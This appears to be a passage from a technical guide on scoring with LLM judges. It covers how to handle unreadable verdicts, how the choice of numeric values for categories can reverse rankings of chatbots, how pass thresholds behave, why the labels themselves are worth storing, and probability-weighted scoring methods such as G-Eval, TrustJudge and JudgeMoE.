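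The early autoevals code gave the submission 0 and stored an error message, both before and after version 0.0.23. An example in Braintrust's current documentation, which grades how coherent a conversation is, does something worse. If the judge returns an empty reply, the code replaces it with "C", the label for an incoherent conversation, and the log shows an ordinary C. It also gives 0 to any label it doesn't recognise, so a perfect conversation gets the lowest score if the judge replies "A." with a full stop.

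Suppose a scorer grades 100 submissions and returns 80 A's, 15 C's and 5 unreadable replies:

- Counting failures as 0 gives 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- Dropping them gives 80 / 95 = 0.842.

The first calculation is correct if all five submissions deserved a C, and the second if they would have scored the same on average as the other 95. If all five deserved an A, the mean would be 0.85, so the mean without failures could be between 0.80 and 0.85. On a scale from 0 to 1, the width of this range always equals the failure rate.

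Dropping failures is usually better than scoring them 0, but it biases a comparison when the judge fails more often on one system's answers and those answers aren't typical. Suppose two chatbots would each get 80 A's and 20 C's on the same 100 questions. The judge gives a readable grade to every answer from the first chatbot but runs out of tokens on ten of the second's longest answers, two of which deserved an A and eight a C. Dropping those ten gives the second chatbot a score of 78 / 90 = 0.867 against the first's 0.80, although the two are equally good. Comparing them on only the 90 questions where both have readable grades removes the advantage if both chatbots deserve the same grade on each question.

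*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about drugs, and uses a judge to score the answers Yes (1), Partial (0.5) or No (0). With a Llama judge, 47% of the verdicts on one mode's answers were unreadable, compared with 30% for a simpler mode with shorter answers. When the unreadable verdicts were dropped, the first mode scored 0.685 and the simpler mode 0.656. Counting them as No would give about 0.36 and 0.46, which reverses the order. With so many unreadable verdicts, neither calculation can show which mode is better. The system stayed ahead of its competitors on the study's overall index either way.

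Extraction failures are often systematic. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), they clustered in particular judges and criteria and, for Gemma 4 31B, in longer prompts. Rerunning the failed items on the local judges at temperature 0 produced the same failures, so simply retrying may not help. Raising the token limit or correcting the extraction pattern is more likely to work. A developer who has saved the raw replies can apply the corrected pattern without calling the judge again.

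Dropping unreadable verdicts is safer when they are rare and evenly spread. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), they stayed below 3% for every judge and were about as common in each condition. A developer can also calculate the result with unreadable verdicts handled in different ways. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) counted them as positive, counted them as negative, and excluded them. The estimated error rate changed by less than 0.02 for five of the seven judges and by at most 0.061 for the other two.

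Several different events can leave a submission without an ordinary label, and the scorer should record them separately:

| What happened | Suggested handling |
|---|---|
| The evaluated model returned nothing | Give the lowest score |
| The judge chose "skip" because the criterion doesn't apply | Leave out of the mean and count as a skip |
| The judge refused to grade | Leave out and count as a refusal |
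| The judge's reply has no readable label | Leave out and count as a failure |
| The connection or the scoring code failed | Fix or retry, then leave out and count as an error |

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separates refusals from unreadable replies because they reveal different things about the judge, even though both leave the score empty.

The developer should report the failure count next to the mean, for example "0.842 on 95 of 100 submissions, 5 unreadable", with a separate count for each system being compared. If the failure rate is larger than the difference between two systems, the failures alone could have decided which one scored higher. Repeated grading can also hide failures. If Inspect grades a submission twice and gets one "correct" and one unreadable reply, by default it reports a score of 1 and no unscored submissions, so the developer has to count failures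 in the individual runs. Ayyagari's scripts stopped an evaluation if more than 1% of verdicts in a run were unreadable, which catches a broken pattern before it affects thousands of grades.

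## Turning categories into numbers

Once the scorer has a readable label, it looks up the matching number in the table of choice scores. These numbers set how much worse one kind of answer is than another, so two developers who agree on every label can still disagree about which chatbot is better. The numbers can't be derived from the submissions because they depend on what the developer wants from the chatbot.

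### One set of categories, four tables

Scores for the five factuality categories, which describe how an answer relates to a reference answer, vary widely between sources. The autoevals library gives a subset of the reference 0.4 and a superset 0.6. The same numbers appear in *vitest-evals*, a testing package that reimplements the autoevals scorer, and in *Challenge 6.3*, a lesson from a free online course. Promptfoo by default gives full credit to every category except contradiction. OpenAI's 2024 cookbook gives supersets no credit because its experiment was designed to detect invented details. Promptfoo's guide *Evaluating factuality* gives a fourth set of scores as an example of custom weights.

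| Category | autoevals | Promptfoo default | OpenAI cookbook | Promptfoo custom example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: subset | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B: superset | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C: same details | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: harmless difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

All four use the same numbers only for C and D. The order of the categories also differs, since autoevals ranks a superset above a subset and the cookbook does the opposite.

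Suppose two chatbots, X and Y, each answer 100 questions, and the judge sorts the answers like this:

| Chatbot | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Y | 30 | 5 | 40 | 20 | 5 |

X often says more than the reference, while Y often says less. With the autoevals table, X scores (10 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.6 + 30 × 1 + 15 × 0 + 5 × 1) / 100 = 0.63. The other means follow in the same way:

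| Table | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoevals | 0.63 | 0.60 | X |
| Promptfoo default | 0.85 | 0.80 | X |
| OpenAI cookbook | 0.40 | 0.60 | Y |
| Promptfoo custom example | 0.755 | 0.775 | Y |

The labels are the same in every row. With only 100 answers per chatbot, most of these leads are small enough to be due to chance, but Y's lead of 0.20 under the cookbook's table is too large for that.

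It is easy to find out what the ranking depends on. X has 20 fewer A's than Y, 35 more B's and 10 fewer C's. If a is the score for A and b the score for B, and C scores 1 and D scores 0, then X leads when

35b > 20a + 10

Autoevals uses a = 0.4, so b has to be above 0.51, and its value of 0.6 is high enough. Both Promptfoo tables use a = 1, so b has to be above 0.86. The default b of 1 is high enough, but the custom value of 0.8 is not, so the seemingly small cut from 1 to 0.8 changes the winner.

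Promptfoo suggests lowering the superset score if the developer worries about incorrect additions, the subset score if answers have to be comprehensive, and the score for harmless differences if precise wording matters. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much to lower each score. *Challenge 6.3* doesn't justify its exact numbers either. It gives an incomplete answer 0.4 because such an answer is better than a wrong one and worse than a perfect one, but 0.1 or 0.9 would also fit that reason. The lesson also describes a superset as "correct and more detailed" without explaining why it loses 0.4 points.

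### Nominal, ordinal and interval scales

Whether a mean makes sense depends on what the numbers stand for. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of scale, three of which matter here.

A *nominal* scale only names things. The language of an answer is nominal, so a developer can count the French and German answers but can't compute an average language. An *ordinal* scale also ranks. "Very helpful" is better than "somewhat helpful", which is better than "not helpful", so a developer can also measure what share of the answers are at least somewhat helpful. On an *interval* scale, the differences between values are also meaningful. For example, the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C.

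Taking a mean requires an interval scale because the result depends on the distances between categories, not just their order. With A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0, an A and a C have the same mean as two B's, but the order of the categories doesn't imply that the two pairs are equally good. Giving one customer a perfect answer and another a useless one may be better or worse than giving both a mostly complete answer.

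If a developer replaces every score s with u + v × s, where v is above 0, the mean becomes u + v × mean and the ranking of the chatbots stays the same. It therefore doesn't matter whether scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. But a change that preserves only the order of the categories can reverse the ranking of the chatbots. An example is squaring the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 to get 1, 0.25 and 0, which still keeps A above B and B above C.

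Rescaling can't correct a mapping that spaces the categories wrongly. According to AWS, Amazon Bedrock's judge grades logical coherence on a five-point scale, and Bedrock then normalises the result. If the five points were evenly spaced, they stay evenly spaced, even if the differences in quality between the grades are unequal.

The helpfulness categories have an order, but the spacing between them is undefined until someone assigns B a number. The factuality categories do not even have a fixed order, because the ranking of A and B depends on whether the developer considers omissions or additions worse.

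Scorers with two categories don't have this problem. Any table that scores "yes" above "no" is a rescaling of 1 and 0, so it ranks the chatbots by their share of "yes".

### Where two systems swap places

With three ordered categories, a developer can set A to 1 and C to 0 without losing anything, since rescaling doesn't matter. Only the score for B is left to choose. Call it m. If p(A) and p(B) are the shares of A's and B's, then

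mean = p(A) + m × p(B)

For two systems, write Δp(A) for X's share of A's minus Y's, and Δp(B) likewise. X's lead is Δp(A) + m × Δp(B). It is zero, and the systems swap places, at

m* = −Δp(A) / Δp(B)

If one new support bot, X, gets 50% A's, 10% B's and 40% C's, and another, Y, gets 40% A's, 35% B's and 25% C's, then Δp(A) = 0.10, Δp(B) = −0.25 and m* = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4.

| Score for B | X | Y |
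|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.4875 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The 0.25 row is the table with squared scores, and it does reverse the result of the usual 0.5.

The crossing point describes a trade between customers. Out of 100 customers, switching from X to Y moves a net 15 from a useless answer to a partial one and a net 10 from a full answer to a partial one. The 15 gain m each and the 10 lose 1 − m each, so Y is better when 15m > 10(1 − m), which again gives m > 0.4. A product manager can judge whether that trade is worthwhile without knowing anything about scoring.

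At m = 0 the mean is the share of A's, and at m = 1 it is the share of answers that aren't C's. The difference between two systems' means changes linearly with m, so changing m can change which system ranks higher only if one has more A's and the other has fewer C's. This is common, since a cautious chatbot tends to produce fewer complete answers and also fewer useless ones.

Developers rarely explain how they chose the number for each category. In its documentation, Braintrust scores a B at 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for the coherence of a conversation, without explaining the difference. Scoring a B at 0.6 instead of 0.5 can change which of two systems ranks higher.

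### When no table can reverse the ranking

Some comparisons are safe from all of this. Number the categories from 1 (best) to K (worst), with scores s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_K, and let F(k) be the share of submissions in the best k categories. Every submission gets at least s_K, plus one step, s_k − s_(k+1), for each boundary it clears. The mean is therefore

mean = s_K + sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of (s_k − s_(k+1)) × F(k)

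and X's lead over Y is

sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of (s_k − s_(k+1)) × (F_X(k) − F_Y(k))

In a table that respects the order, no step from one category to the next better one is negative. If X also has at least as large a share as Y in the best category, in the best two, and so on down the list, then no term in the sum is negative and X can't fall behind Y. But if Y has the larger share in the best k categories for some k, a table that gives those categories 1 and the rest 0 puts Y ahead. Separating the tied scores very slightly gives the same result.

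The condition is called *first-order stochastic dominance*, and checking it takes a minute. Add a third bot, Z, with 50% A's, 30% B's and 20% C's:

| Bot | Best category (A) | Best two (A or B) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | 75% |
| Z | 50% | 80% |

Z at least matches both rivals in both columns, so it never ranks behind either of them for any m from 0 to 1. X and Y each win one column, so their ranking depends on m. The size of Z's lead also depends on m. Z beats X by 0.2 × m, which is 0.10 if a B is worth 0.5 and almost nothing if a B is worth little.

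The rule only covers tables that rank the categories in the same order, which limits its use with the factuality set. If a new version of a chatbot changes some superset answers to subset answers and changes nothing else, its score rises under every table that uses the cookbook's order and falls under every table that uses the autoevals order.

### Half credit

Many scorers set the middle category at 0.5, apparently because it is halfway. Inspect does this when a developer switches on partial credit. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the reference page for Inspect's scoring functions, the judge's letter (C, P or I) remains the recorded grade, and a separate function converts it to a number when Inspect computes a metric such as accuracy. A developer who disagrees with 0.5 can supply a different function.

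The name "accuracy" is misleading when some answers are graded P. UK AISI defines accuracy as the proportion of answers that are correct. But 50 C's, 30 P's and 20 I's give an accuracy of 0.65, even though only half of the answers are correct.

Adding a partial-credit grade also changes which answers get the other two grades. Suppose a judge with two grades gives 60 C's and 40 I's, for a score of 0.60. When it can also give a P, it changes five of the C's and fifteen of the I's to P's, and the score becomes 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.65. The system under test hasn't improved, so scores from runs with and without the option aren't comparable.

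Half credit has a more precise meaning when the middle category is "I don't know". One of Braintrust's example graders for short factual answers gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for not attempting the question and 0 for an incorrect answer. The reference page for UK AISI's framework also lists a "no answer" grade, which is worth 0 by default, the same as a wrong answer.

These two tables reward different behaviour. A model that has probability q of being right earns q on average by answering and m by declining, so answering pays only when q is above m. At m = 0, a wild guess never hurts. At m = 0.5, a guess pays only if it is more likely right than wrong. The value of m can also come from the harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c, then rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 gives

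m = c / (1 + c)

Half credit for declining therefore implies that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might in a service that answers questions about medicines, declining should score 0.8.

The score m given to a declined question can easily change a ranking. On a set of 100 questions, a model that answers all of them and gets 60 right scores 0.60 whatever the value of m. A model that gets 55 right and 15 wrong and declines 30 scores 0.55 with m = 0 and 0.70 with m = 0.5.

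Braintrust's grader uses A for correct, B for incorrect and C for not attempted, with scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. If a developer applies the usual mapping of A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0 instead, incorrect answers get half credit and unattempted questions get none, and no error message appears.

### Pass thresholds

Many tools turn the number back into a category by comparing it with a threshold. Braintrust marks a score as passing if it meets or exceeds a threshold that the developer sets between 0 and 1. With a categorical scorer, moving the threshold changes the results only when it crosses one of the possible scores. If A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and 0, every threshold above 0.5 fails all the B's, and every threshold above 0 and up to 0.5 passes them all. The 0.7 in the documentation therefore has the same effect as 0.51 or 1, and doesn't mean "70% helpful".

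A score can be interpreted only with the table that maps categories to numbers. With a threshold of 0.6, a B fails on the helpfulness scorer, where B is 0.5, but passes on the coherence scorer, where B is 0.6. A team that applies one threshold to all its scorers sets different standards without meaning to.

With the autoevals scores, the factuality set has three distinct thresholds. The pass rates for the first pair of chatbots, X and Y, are as follows:

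| Threshold | Categories that pass | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6, up to 1 | C, E | 35% | 45% |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | B, C, E | 75% | 50% |
| Above 0, up to 0.4 | A, B, C, E | 85% | 80% |

These are the cumulative shares from the proof, so a developer can check for dominance by comparing pass rates. Here Y has the higher pass rate in the strictest row, and X has the higher rate in the other two.

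A threshold on the mean behaves differently because it lets good answers offset bad ones. The main example in *vitest-evals* requires an average factuality score of 0.6. A chatbot that matches the reference on 60 questions and contradicts it on 40 scores exactly 0.6 and passes. A chatbot whose answers are all true but incomplete scores 0.4 and fails. Few teams would want that outcome. If a team is worried about contradictions, a limit on the share of D's is a better test than a threshold on the mean.

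Another example on the same page sets the threshold at 0.8 for just one question, which asks for the capital of France and has "Paris" as the reference answer. An answer that adds the population of Paris is a superset and scores 0.6, so it fails here but would have passed under the 0.6 threshold.

In Promptfoo, an answer fails if it scores 0 and passes if it scores anything higher. Lowering the superset score from 1 to 0.8 therefore changes the mean but not the pass rate. To make supersets fail, the developer has to set their score to 0. With the guide's custom weights, Y has the higher mean even though X passes more of the questions (85% against 80%).

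Thresholds can also determine whether a pipeline runs another scorer. UK AISI describes a cascade option in Inspect that runs cheap scorers first and stops as soon as one reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 1, so a P from a cheap judge sends the answer on to the next scorer. If a developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, the cascade stops at the P and the answer never reaches a better judge.

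Some graders, such as OpenAI's label grader, have the developer name the passing labels instead of assigning each label a number. In an example from Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders*, the grader labels statements positive, neutral or negative, and the first two pass. This is equivalent to scoring the labels 1, 1 and 0, but anyone who reads the settings can see that neutral is considered good enough. A pass rate also avoids unequal steps between labels, because a score that is either 1 or 0 has only one step.

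The drawback is that the grader can't detect changes within the passing group. If a chatbot's replies go from 80% positive and 15% neutral to 20% positive and 75% neutral, its pass rate stays at 95%. Microsoft's numerical grader, by contrast, returns a score and gives no verdict unless the developer sets a threshold.

### Choosing the numbers

A single number is still useful. Braintrust says developers use one to track quality over time, compute averages, set thresholds, and rank outputs. Developers eventually have to choose which version of the chatbot to release, and choosing between more complete answers and fewer useless ones puts a relative value on the two, even if nobody writes it down. Recording that value in a table at least makes it visible and lets developers apply it the same way every week. A mean can also detect movement between any two categories, which a pass rate can't.

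The objection that categories are ordinal is weaker when the developer uses the numbers to express how much each category is worth, rather than to measure the text. Suppose A scores 1 and C scores 0. If the team is indifferent between two B's and an A plus a C, then 0.5 is the right score for a B, and the mean is the average value of an answer. Problems arise when nobody chose the numbers deliberately.

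The best source for the numbers is the cost of each kind of answer. For a category with cost c,

score = (cost of the worst category − c) / (cost of the worst category − cost of the best)

Suppose a company finds that 5% of customers phone support after an A, 33% after a B and 75% after a C. If A scores 1 and C scores 0, B scores (75 − 33) / (75 − 5) = 0.6. The mean score then gives the expected share of customers who phone, which is 75% − 70% × mean. For support bots X and Y, with means of 0.56 and 0.61, the expected shares are 35.8% and 32.3%. A manager can use the price of a call to express that difference in money.

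The consequences of answers can also show that a category is too broad. The reworded helpfulness scale put answers with no correct step and answers with a wrong step into C. If the first kind leads to a phone call and the second locks the customer out of the account, one number can't represent both, and the developer should split the category.

For supersets in the factuality set, part of the value judgment turns out to be a question of fact. Suppose a superset with true additions is as good as a full match, and one with a false addition is as bad as a contradiction. If a share q of supersets contain a false addition, the right score is

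b = 1 − q

Under this assumption, the cookbook's 0 means that every addition is false, Promptfoo's default of 1 means that none are, and the 0.6 in autoevals means that 40% are. A person can estimate the actual share by checking a sample. If a subset is worth 0.5, the first chatbot, X, leads Y when b is above 0.57, which means that fewer than 43% of the supersets contain something false. X produced 40 supersets, which a person could read in an afternoon.

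The check should cover each chatbot separately. A table gives every B the same score, but one chatbot's B answers may add true details while the other's add invented ones. The categories should separate these cases, since no single value of b would be fair to both chatbots.

A team with no cost data can replace the formula with a hypothetical exchange, asking whether it would accept two B's in place of an A and a C. The value of m is above 0.5 if the team would gladly accept and below 0.5 if it would refuse. Changing the proportions narrows the range. For example, a team that would accept three B's in place of one A and two C's puts m above a third.

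Such questions produce a range rather than a single value, so the developer should test the ranking across the whole range. Suppose the range for the support bots is 0.3 to 0.7. Z is at least as good as X and better than Y throughout that range. X and Y swap order at 0.4, so the developer should report that Y is better than X if a partial answer is worth more than 0.4 of a full one. With five categories, the same test is an inequality like the one for a and b above, but computing the mean under three or four plausible tables works nearly as well.

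The team should fix the range before it sees the results. Because the ranking changes when a B is worth 0.4, anyone who knows the category shares can choose a table that makes either bot win. The table should also stay fixed over time. Raising a B from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts support bot Y's mean by 0.035, which looks like progress on a chart of weekly scores even though no answer has improved.

### Keeping the label

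All of these checks need the share of answers in each category, which may be impossible to recover if the scorer saves only numbers. With the autoevals table, a score of 1 could be a C or an E. With the cookbook's table, a 0 could be a contradiction or a correct answer with an extra detail, a distinction a developer would want to look into. Averaging loses more information, since a mean of 0.6 under the autoevals table could come from 100 supersets or from 60 matches and 40 contradictions.

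A scorer's code determines whether the letter is saved along with the number. The scorer printed in *vitest-evals* returns the number and the judge's rationale, but not the letter. The nearly identical scorer in *Challenge 6.3* has one extra line that saves the letter too. Braintrust says that autoevals may put the selected choice in a result's metadata, but warns that metadata field names differ between scorers, so a developer who wants to collect the labels should look at a real result first.

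Inspect's frequency metric can report the proportion or count of each category, according to UK AISI. If the developer lists all the categories in advance, those the judge never chose appear as 0. Otherwise they are missing from the report, and a reader may not know that "unsure", for example, was an option. When the evaluation runs each question several times, the metric counts every run as a separate observation.

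Other tools now store the label itself as the result. *Categorical LLM-as-a-Judge Scores* (Pakzad, 2026) announced in March that judges in Langfuse, a platform for monitoring and testing AI applications, can return a category from a fixed list. The suggested lists include "resolved, needs_follow_up, escalate" for support replies and "safe, needs_review, blocked" for safety. These labels are instructions about what to do next, and an average of them would mean little. A developer can also let the judge pick several labels at once, so the labels' shares can add up to more than 100%.

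Pakzad still recommends numbers for qualities that vary continuously, such as helpfulness. Treating helpfulness as continuous is reasonable, but a judge's rating of 0.7 isn't on an interval scale, and neither are the numbers from a table that maps categories to numbers. The sizes of the steps between the judge's ratings are unknown, and the developer can't inspect or change them afterwards.

Braintrust's classifiers likewise keep the judge's choice as a label, along with the reasoning. They have no pass thresholds, and the judge can't pick more than one label. Developers can set up judge-based classifiers only in Braintrust's web interface, so a team that keeps its scorers in code has to write its own function to call the judge.

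A team that stores labels can still compute a mean. Code can use a table to convert the saved labels to numbers, and if the team later decides that a partial answer is worth 0.6, it can recalculate last year's scores in seconds without calling the judge again.

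## Using the probabilities of all the categories

A judge that returns "A" may have been almost certain of it or may have barely preferred it to B. The label probabilities show the difference, and a scorer can use them by averaging the choice scores instead of looking up just one:

expected score = Σ p(label) × score(label)

Suppose a judge grades two submissions with A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0:

| Submission | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Most likely label | Its score | Expected score |
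|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | A | 1 | 0.45 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.65 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | A | 1 | 0.55 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.575 |

A scorer that uses only the label gives both submissions a 1. The expected score is lower for the second submission, even though it is more likely to get an A, because it also has a 40% chance of getting a C.

### From token probabilities to a score

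The scorer finds the token where the judge states its choice and reads the probability of each label at that position. It drops all other tokens, rescales the label probabilities to add up to 1, and applies the formula. Model providers usually return the natural logarithm of each probability, so the scorer has to compute p = exp(log-probability) before rescaling.

Rescaling matters when the judge might have written something other than a label. For example, if the raw probabilities are 0.36 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.12 for C, with the other 0.20 on tokens such as "The", dividing each label's probability by their total, 0.80, gives the first submission's probabilities and its score of 0.65. Without rescaling, the score would be 0.52, which is 0.13 lower because of how the judge tends to word its answers.

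A label can also have several tokens, such as "A" with and without a space in front. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up all the forms of each verdict before rescaling. For a yes-or-no judge, this gives

p(yes) = (sum over all forms of "yes") / (sum over all forms of "yes" and "no")

which is the expected score when yes = 1 and no = 0. To find the right token, *ReGround* (2026) checks the last character of the judge's reply. If that isn't a label, it looks for the last token that is one, and it repeats the call if there is none.

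Providers often return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely label may be missing. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, uses two labels and gives one a probability of 1 when the other is missing. This is usually harmless, since a missing token can't be more likely than the last token on the list. If the last token has a probability of 0.0001, the error is negligible.

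### G-Eval

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) made early use of this calculation, with GPT models rating summaries and dialogue. Reading a single score had two problems. One digit, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated the ratings, and the judges returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. Weighting each score by its probability addressed both problems.

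Their GPT-3.5 model returned token probabilities, but GPT-4 didn't at the time, so they sampled GPT-4's rating 20 times at temperature 1 and used each score's share of the samples as its probability. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings on SummEval, a set of news summaries that people rated on four criteria. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, while Kendall's counts the pairs that the judge puts in the right or wrong order.

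| Judge | Spearman, single score | Spearman, weighted | Kendall, single score | Kendall, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

The gain for GPT-4 was small, and on Kendall's measure weighting made it look worse. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute this to ties, which count neither for nor against the judge. A judge that gives two similar summaries the same score avoids the risk of ordering them wrongly. This explanation is plausible, but the case for weighting GPT-4's scores then depends on a difference of 0.012.

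The chain of thought mentioned in G-Eval's abstract is a list of evaluation steps that the model writes once for each criterion. The prompt then asks only for the score, so the judge doesn't reason about the individual summary first, and its label probabilities don't depend on one particular argument.

### What the most likely label leaves out

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the most likely label discards information. Suppose a judge gives score s a probability of 1 − e and score t a probability of e, where e is below 0.5. The most likely score is always s, so a judge that is 99% sure of s and one that is 51% sure return the same score. The expected score, s + e × (t − s), changes with e.

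The proof doesn't show that the discarded information is about the submission's quality, since e could just as well reflect a bias toward a letter. The expected score also discards information. It is 0.5 when A and C each have a probability of 0.5, and also when B has a probability of 1. A developer may want a person to read the submission in the first case but not in the second, so the log should keep the probabilities as well as the expected score.

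Wang, Song and colleagues tested the effect on about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from two benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 and also compared the two directly. A pair counted as a conflict if the scores and the comparison disagreed, including when the scores tied but the comparison had a winner. TrustJudge asks for a score out of 100, computes the expected score and converts it back to the original scale.

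| Judge | Single score | G-Eval weighting | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Between 74% and 95% of the reduction comes from the weighting that G-Eval already used. A finer scale can also leave some scores out of the weighting, which doesn't happen with A/B/C scorers. The experiment used only the 20 most likely tokens, so with 100 possible scores it left out at least 80 scores.

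Part of the reduction may come from how the study counts conflicts. Expected scores rarely tie, and even breaking ties at random would remove about half of the conflicts in which only the scores had tied. It would also create new conflicts where the comparison had tied too. The accuracy results are less impressive. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the human-checked score than the single score was in 45–57% of cases, depending on the judge. The comparison by Wang, Zhang and Choi, in which the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases, is better evidence for weighting because it measured accuracy against known answers.

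The benefit also varied by task. In a smaller test with three judges, neither form of weighting reduced the average number of conflicts on mathematics questions, and TrustJudge raised Qwen2.5 7B's conflict rate on writing from 20.95% to 30.00%. Weighting also does not make a poor judge reliable. A version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had conflicts on 58.75% of pairs when using single scores and 49.28% when using TrustJudge.

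TrustJudge's formula gives wrong scores if used as printed, because it applies the exponential function to the probabilities instead of their logarithms. If a judge is completely certain of an A, the printed formula gives A a probability of 2.718 / (2.718 + 1 + 1) = 0.58 and B and C 0.21 each, so the score is 0.68 instead of 1. The paper's text describes the inputs as logits, which suggests a notation error. A scorer only needs to divide each label's probability by the sum of the labels' probabilities.

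### Pooling the probabilities of several judges

A developer using several judges can combine their probabilities before computing a score, which keeps more information than a majority vote on their labels. Liu, James and colleagues built JudgeMoE to do this with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, each prompted to return only a score.

For every submission, a small neural network reads each judge's probabilities, along with summaries such as how confident the judge is, and assigns the judge a weight. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from one submission to the next. JudgeMoE then combines the probabilities of each score k:

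q(k) ∝ exp((1 / T) × Σ w_j × log p_j(k))

Here p_j(k) is the probability that judge j gives to score k, w_j is the judge's weight, and T is a temperature, set to 0.7. The full formula adds a tiny constant to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The final score is the expected score under q.

Multiplying probabilities in this way favors categories that the judges agree on, but it also lets one judge sharply reduce a category's combined probability by giving it a value near zero. Suppose two judges have equal weight and T = 1. One gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the other gives them 0.001, 0.50 and 0.499. A simple average would give A a probability of 0.45, but the formula gives it 0.09. The network therefore has to learn when to ignore a judge, which requires submissions with human scores.

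In the same study's test of five scoring ranges, the expected score agreed better with people than the most likely score did in most of the usable runs. Liu, James and colleagues also varied the inputs to the combining network. Its average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.263 with only the most likely scores, 0.310 with only the expected scores, 0.367 with both, and 0.378 with further summaries of the probabilities added. The last increase is small enough to be due to chance, so a developer who stores the label and the expected score keeps most of the useful information.

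JudgeMoE's own gains are less certain. Liu, James and colleagues tested it on 16 settings, each a dataset paired with a scoring range. On average, it correlated with human scores by 0.039 more than the best single judge in the pool, and it was ahead in 12 of the 16 settings. The comparison is demanding because the study picked the best judge for each setting with hindsight. But the settings aren't independent, since each dataset appears with two ranges. The average gain was 0.025 over a pool with fixed weights that allow for the judges' shared errors. JudgeMoE was ahead of that pool in 9 of the 16 settings, which could easily be chance.

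Across eight settings with separate validation and test data, the fixed-weight pool had an average correlation of 0.337, compared with 0.30–0.32 for JudgeMoE. JudgeMoE's worst failure was on translations rated from 1 to 5, where its correlation was 0.038 and the best single judge's was 0.141. One of the six judges tended to rank good translations below bad ones. When the researchers kept only the two best judges and retrained the network, JudgeMoE's correlation rose to 0.165.

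A larger judge may be the simpler choice. Across four settings, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.571, Qwen2.5 72B averaged 0.536, and JudgeMoE averaged 0.497. JudgeMoE beat each of the larger judges in only one setting, and by a rough estimate its six small judges needed 1.43 times as much computation as DeepSeek. But a three-judge version of JudgeMoE beat Qwen2.5 72B in three other tests, so a developer who already has human scores could try both JudgeMoE and a larger judge.

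### When the judge reasons first

When a judge reasons before it chooses, the label probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote, so the full expected score is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. TrustJudge's experiment used one explanation per score, so its results don't show how much scores vary with the reasoning. A developer can estimate the full expected score by running the judge several times and averaging the expected scores from the runs. If the judge doesn't return token probabilities, the developer can instead average the choice scores of the returned labels, which estimates the same quantity with more noise.

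For a single submission, sampling is a crude substitute for reading the probabilities directly. The standard error of the average score is the standard deviation of one run's score divided by the square root of the number of runs. The two submissions at the start of this section have standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.48, so 20 runs give standard errors of 0.08 and 0.11. Their expected scores differ by only 0.075, and each submission would need about 250 runs for that gap to be twice its standard error. With 20 runs, a label with a probability of 5% also has a 36% chance of never appearing.

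Sampling works much better for estimating the mean of a dataset. A label sampled at temperature 1 is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the expected score, and the noise largely cancels out over many submissions. If half of a dataset's 1,000 submissions are like the first one and half are like the second, the mean expected score is 0.6125. Sampling one label per submission gives the same result to within about 0.013 (one standard error) and doesn't require token probabilities. Using the most likely label instead would score every submission 1, so the mean would be 1 however many submissions there were. Expected scores are therefore most useful for ranking individual submissions or for replacing a judge that runs at temperature zero.

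The temperature has to be 1 for this to work, because lower values pull the average toward the score of the most likely label.

### Which models return probabilities

Developers who run an open-weight judge can read its token probabilities, but many hosted models don't provide them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message from GPT-5 series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

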